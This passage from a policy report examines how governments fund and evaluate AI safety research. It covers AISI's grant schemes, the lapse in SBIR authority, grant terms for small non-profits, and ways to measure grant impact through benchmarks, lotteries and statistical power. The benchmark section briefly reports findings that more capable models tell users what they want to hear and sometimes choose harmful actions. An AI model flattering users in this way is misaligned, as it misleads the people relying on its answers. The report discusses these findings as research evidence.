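AISI's laboratory also makes it a better funder. Its staff test models themselves, so they are likely to know which failures occur in practice and whether a proposed method is new. In the Challenge Fund, a member of AISI's research staff worked with each shortlisted applicant on the full proposal, usually for about two weeks. AISI also told applicants that it might use their results in its own tests of models, which would give a successful project an immediate user. It offered extra computing power in some cases, but did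 not promise access to companies' unreleased models, which would probably need the companies' consent.

Doing both jobs creates conflicts, even if everyone at AISI behaves well:

- A researcher who finds a flaw in AISI's own tests may have to ask AISI for the next grant.
- AISI needs companies to cooperate with its testing, so it may hesitate to fund outsiders whose results would embarrass them.
- The people AISI most wants to fund are often the people it most wants to hire. If it recruited three members of a five-person team, it could end a project that it was paying for.
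- When money is short, managers will usually cancel a future grant round before they dismiss their own staff.

There is no public evidence that AISI has refused a grant to protect itself or a company. The Alignment Project's missing second round is consistent with the last problem, but AISI has not explained it. A separate grants budget that managers could not spend on the laboratory would help. Another public body, such as UKRI, could fund research that checks AISI's methods, so that critics of AISI would not depend on it for money.

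### What a gap in funding does

Congress let the legal authority for SBIR expire and did not renew it until April 2026, more than six months later. Cohen, Feldman and Stern explain in Issues in Science and Technology that this kind of uncertainty hurts small firms, because a firm cannot sensibly decide whether to hire engineers, start on a new technology or look for matching investment if it does not know whether the programme will exist next year.

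Nobody seems to have estimated how many firms closed or lost staff, but the potential costs are worrying. Suppose a firm has just finished a first-phase project and has five employees who cost $60,000 a month. Waiting six months for a chance at a second-phase award would cost it $360,000, more than the largest first-phase award the law allows. If its savings cover three months, it must start dismissing people well before Congress acts. A large defence contractor could instead move its engineers to another contract.

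Some of the damage may be permanent. The researchers Babina and colleagues followed usually did not regain their federal funding when funding for their field recovered. An engineer who has moved to an AI company at twice the salary is unlikely to return when a grant round reopens.

Cohen, Feldman and Stern want Congress to make SBIR permanent instead of renewing it every five years or so. That would prevent gaps in the programme, but it would also remove a regular occasion to ask whether it should continue. A government could instead keep the end date and set a deadline for deciding on renewal at least a year before it. If legislators missed that deadline, the programme would automatically continue for another year.

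Funders can do several other things to protect the organisations they support.

A funder could promise three years of core funding and confirm one further year each spring. The organisation would then always know its income for at least the next two years, but the funder couldn't quickly move this money to a better idea.

With £30 million for three-year grants, a funder could hold one large round every three years or a £10 million round every year. With annual rounds, a rejected team waits one year to reapply instead of three. The grants also overlap, so if a new minister cancels a round, two-thirds of them are still running. Annual rounds cost little beyond some extra administration, so they are probably the best place to start.

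The grant agreement should promise a period of paid notice. An organisation that loses its core funding has to end leases and make staff redundant, which can easily take six months. Grants can also stop without warning partway through. *The rules of science funding have changed* (Vergano, 2026) reports that the NIH terminated nearly 5,900 grants in 2025.

A group of ten people who each cost £120,000 a year needs £300,000 in reserve to survive three months without income. It cannot save that much if every funder only reimburses money the group has already spent. If a funder let it keep 5 per cent of a £1.2 million annual grant, it would reach £300,000 in five years.

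### Terms a small non-profit can accept

A non-profit may win a public grant that it cannot afford to accept. The Challenge Fund's largest award is £200,000 for a year's work, or about £16,700 a month. AISI pays monthly in arrears, so if each payment takes a month to arrive, the group must find about £33,000 before it receives anything. If it also misses a milestone by two months and AISI withholds payment, that rises to about £67,000. Paying quarterly in advance would solve the problem, and the funder could recover unspent money at the end.

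Overheads are costs that no single project causes, such as rent, accounting, insurance and legal advice. Suppose a project has direct costs of £160,000, and the organisation's overheads add 25 per cent, or £40,000. If the funder pays only 10 per cent for overheads, the organisation loses £24,000, and a second grant on the same terms would double the loss. Correa points out that universities have long hidden the real cost of research by subsidising it from other income. They can use tuition fees for this, but a safety group usually has only donations. The funder should pay the actual overheads, up to a limit, and check them against the group's accounts.

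A limit on salaries can have the same effect. If a grant pays at most £90,000 a year for an engineer who costs £150,000, a team with two engineers has to raise the other £120,000 elsewhere. Ministers may not want to defend high salaries in public, but a cheaper engineer may take much longer or be unable to do the work. Governments would do better to judge whether the whole project is worth its price.

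Security checks are necessary for some projects. The law that renewed SBIR added a security review, and ARIA expected high security standards from its planned non-profit. But a four-month check would cost a five-person team £200,000 in salaries if the team could not start work until it was finished. The checks should depend on what the team will handle. A mathematician working from published papers needs very few, while a team with the internal files of an unreleased model needs strict ones. The grant should pay for secure computers and the time the checks take.

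Rules on nationality and legal form exclude some groups. A non-profit safety group cannot apply to SBIR, even if all its staff are American. The Challenge Fund sensibly accepted foreign applicants, since AISI wants everyone to be able to use the research, and a good test for deception is just as useful to Britain if someone in Toronto invents it. But foreign recipients are harder to audit, and a British official may have little idea whether a small overseas charity is sound. The funder could pay the grant through a university or established charity in the recipient's country, which would check the accounts for a fee.

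## How would a government know whether its funding worked?

Accounts can show that a safety group spent its grant on the agreed work, but not that the work made AI safer. To measure that, a government would have to compare the harm AI systems caused with the harm they would have caused without the research, and nobody can observe the latter. The worst accidents are also rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that the funding worked.

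A funder can instead track the steps between a grant and a safer system. A team finds something true, other people learn about it, someone changes how they build, test or regulate AI, and fewer systems fail. Each usual measure covers only one or two of these steps. The timings in the table are rough estimates.

| Measure | What it misses | When it becomes useful |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and citations | Whether anyone acted on the work | Papers after a year, citations after three |
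| Outside groups using a tool | Whether the tool catches real failures | Within a year for software |
| Adoption by AI companies | Good research that companies find inconvenient, and methods they use in secret | One to three years |
| Changes to standards | Whether companies comply, and whose research prompted the change | Three years or more |
| People trained who stay in the field | Whether they would have joined it anyway | Two to five years |
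| Expert judgement of the results | Ideas that the experts wrongly dismiss | Five years or more |

Citations are a particularly poor way to compare AI safety groups, because so many go to AI companies' papers. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), academic papers on generative AI received 22 citations each on average, and company papers received far more. The companies' lead was even greater in research on safety and reliability. Their papers may be better, but the companies also have famous names and the strongest models. A university group could do equally good work and still look unproductive beside them.

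Expert judgement is probably the best of the later measures, if the funder arranges it carefully. Five years after a funding round, reviewers could read the best work of funded and rejected applicants without knowing which were which. They would need to judge how other people had used each result, since even a clever paper may have had no effect.

### Can benchmarks measure progress?

Safety benchmarks may offer a quicker answer, but a model's score can rise simply because the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety scores track capability. It combined each of 26 chat models' results on tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge into a single capability score, then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical,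 and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of identifying everyday moral norms and 0.81 for a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On some other benchmarks, more capable models did worse. They were more likely to tell users what the users wanted to hear (a correlation of −0.67), and they contained more information that could help someone build a weapon (−0.81 to −0.88).

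Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, and they suggest that some researchers have a reason to do this because it appeals to grantmakers. A grantee could report great progress on the misconceptions test just by switching to a newer model. To rule this out, the team should test the same model with and without its method. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such a rule voluntarily, but a funder can require it in the grant agreement.

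The models in that study are long out of date, and later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports that a model's capability was a poor guide to its tendency to choose harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the worst models tested, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly capable, did much better. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, and some still seemed to measure capability. For example, results on a popular social bias test matched those on reasoning tests better than those on other bias tests.

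Other benchmarks have simpler faults. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 81 per cent covered only risks their designers had defined in advance, and 79 per cent relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which can give a rude reply the same weight as instructions for a weapon.

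A funder can use benchmarks to check whether a method does what its inventors promised, but benchmarks are much less useful for judging a whole programme. No benchmark covers a project to develop a theory of what an AI system should forget, and a funder cannot sensibly add that project's results to those of a project on jailbreaks.

### Following the applicants who lost

Good teams often succeed without a grant, so even a perfect measure of their results would not show what the grant achieved. The funder also needs to know what happened to similar teams it turned down. It should keep every application, each reviewer's score, the final ranking and the cut-off, and ask funded and rejected teams the same questions one, three and five years later.

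Rejected applicants have little reason to reply to a follow-up survey, and those who do may be the ones with good results to report. The funder could pay them a small fee to reply and use public records to fill in missing data. The AI Security Institute already has the scores and professional profiles it would need for this, but its application guidance for the Alignment Project does not mention any follow-up of rejected teams.

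Researchers used records from New Zealand's Marsden Fund, which pays for basic research, to estimate the effect of its grants. In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues followed the teams behind 1,263 proposals that reached the fund's second round between 2003 and 2008. They used the panel's evaluations to adjust for the winners having had better proposals. Te Pūnaha Matatini, a New Zealand research centre that Jaffe belonged to, reported that winning a grant led to more papers and citations. It called the study the first rigorous evaluation of any research funding process in the country.

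This adjustment works only if the panel's evaluations capture everything that made the winners better. Howell's comparison of firms just above and below a cut-off relies on a weaker assumption, and a lottery among proposals of near-equal merit requires hardly any. But officials are usually "loath to run experiments", as Howell writes in her NBER summary. They may feel that using a lottery means giving up their duty to choose. Yet a funder with more good proposals than money has to reject some of them anyway, and doing so by lottery helps it learn whether its funding worked.

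Few funders have tested their grants this way, but New Zealand's Health Research Council has done so with a lottery. Barnett and colleagues estimated that winners published 5 per cent fewer papers than losers and received 6 per cent more citations. But the study was so small that the true effect on papers could plausibly have been anything from a 33 per cent fall to a 39 per cent rise. HERC, an Oxford health economics centre involved in the trial, calls the results inconclusive but useful as proof that such a trial can be done. It is now working with the British Academy, whose lottery could provide more data.

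The Academy's experience also shows why a funder should compare applicants within the same round. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …?* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond) found that significantly more people applied after the lottery began, with an especially large increase among Asian and British Asian researchers. If later winners did better or worse than earlier ones, the Academy could not tell whether the lottery or the change in applicants was the cause.

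In safety research, comparing grant winners with losers can miss a grant's benefits because the losing teams can use what the winners publish. If a funded team publishes a good monitoring tool and both groups do better work with it, the comparison shows no difference even though the grant succeeded. The funder can reduce this problem by recording whose results other people used, as well as how well each team did.

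### How many projects would it take?

The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60. Suppose an evaluator follows all 101 for three years and asks a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether an outside group has used its results. The smallest difference the evaluator could reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the share of all projects that succeed, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of funded and unfunded projects. The 2.8 comes from two conventional standards, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when none exists. If about half of the projects succeed, the formula gives 28 percentage points for 60 funded and 41 unfunded projects.

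A grant would therefore have to raise a project's chance of success from about 50 to 78 per cent for the evaluator to reliably detect the effect. If the true effect were 15 percentage points, which would still be very good, the study would miss it about two times in three. A minister might then conclude that the grants had achieved nothing.

| Comparison | Funded | Unfunded | Smallest reliable difference |
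|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the Alignment Project's shortlist | 60 | 41 | 28 points |
| Only those in a lottery, if AISI had first picked the best 30 | 30 | 41 | 34 points |
| The shortlists of both AISI schemes | 80 | 103 | 22 points |
| A pool of several funders | 400 | 400 | 10 points |

The first comparison is also unfair because AISI chose the 60 projects on merit. A lottery would remove that bias but leave fewer projects to compare. The third row adds the Systemic AI Safety Grants, for which AISI funded 20 of 82 shortlisted projects, and compares each funded project only with unfunded ones from the same scheme. Even then, the grants' effect would have to be very large to be detected.

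A trial that compares two ways of choosing projects can be even slower. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical trial to test whether a lottery or a panel picks medical research that does patients more good. The trial would need 264 funded projects to detect a moderate difference. A large funder with four panels would take more than seven years to award that many grants, and the final results would arrive in about year 17.

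Stafford and colleagues conclude that funders need to collaborate. For AI safety, the Alignment Project's partners would be an obvious place to start, because they include several governments and philanthropies. They would have to ask applicants the same questions and define success the same way. UKRI could help. Its metascience unit studies how research funding works, has £49 million for 2026 to 2030 and runs large randomised trials. But Merle Jacob, who reviewed the paper by Stafford and colleagues, pointed out that funders rarely act together and often have different legal powers, and called such trials "a solution in search of a problem".

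Until funders pool their data, a government will have to rely partly on case studies. An evaluator could pick ten projects at random, add the five that look most successful, and trace what happened to each project's results. Including random projects lets the funder learn about its failures as well as its successes. If a company says it adopted a grantee's method, the evaluator should ask which engineers used it, what they used before and whether they were already building something similar. Case studies cannot measure the average effect of a grant, but they can explain a rare, large success that an average would hide.

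### Does AI move too fast for this?

A result that arrives in year 17 would come too late to help decide how to oversee today's models. Even after five years, an evaluator would be judging research on models that nobody uses any more. Late results could still help governments decide how large grants should be and whom to trust with them. Governments will probably still be funding safety research in the 2030s, and the answers to those questions should change more slowly than the models do.

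Within a year, a funder can also find out how long applicants waited for their money, whether grantees managed to hire, whether outside groups have tried the grantees' software and whether early results hold up on a newer model.

A government can also ask the rejected teams whether they went ahead anyway. Suppose all 41 unsuccessful teams on the Alignment Project's shortlist replied, and 30 had found other money and started the same work. That would be a strong sign that much of the Project's spending was replacing private money. If only five had started, the grants were probably paying for research that would not otherwise have happened. The margin of error would be at most about 15 percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell these two results apart.

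A funder can test some changes even sooner, without altering any awards. Stafford and colleagues call this a shadow experiment. For example, AISI could draw 60 winners at random from its shortlist, repeat this thousands of times, and count how many research approaches each draw included. If the real 60 covered fewer approaches than nearly all the random draws, the panel was narrowing the range of research it funded.

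Early measures favour quick work, though, and would have missed the gains of the Howard Hughes investigators. A government should use first-year results to fix a slow payment system or a confusing application form, and wait longer before deciding that the research has failed.

### What to settle before the first grant

Lerner complained that few governments plan a proper evaluation of their venture programmes. A government that starts its evaluation late may find that nobody kept the rejected applications. The funder should settle four things before it invites applications.

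A government should write down the programme's aims and choose one main outcome to measure. If an evaluator tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5 per cent significance level, at least one has a 64 per cent chance of appearing to show an effect even if the grants did nothing. The main outcome could be whether a developer, regulator or outside research group has used a project's results within three years. A benchmark would be a risky choice because benchmarks quickly go out of date, as *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) points out.

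The application form should ask for permission to collect data on every applicant for several years, and the funder should record who else pays for each team's work.

The evaluator should be independent of the funder and its grantees, and free to publish its findings. Under the Alignment Project's guidance, grantees send a final report to the Project's own team, which checks whether they achieved what they agreed to do. That is a reasonable way to manage a grant, but the team also chose the projects and would naturally like them to succeed.

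Finally, the evaluation needs its own budget. DSIT (2025), the British science ministry, expects to spend about 1 to 10 per cent of a programme's budget on evaluation. For the £27 million Alignment Project, that is between £270,000 and £2.7 million. The ministry also requires an evaluation steering group for programmes that cost more than £40 million, a threshold the Project falls below. The ministry has commissioned an evaluation of AISI itself, with findings due by early 2026, but it covers only AISI's first two years, which is too early for the alignment grantees to have achieved much. At 3 per cent, the Project could spend £100,000 a year for eight years following its applicants. It should set that money aside at the start, because a ministry short of money will find it easy to cancel a survey of people it stopped funding years ago.
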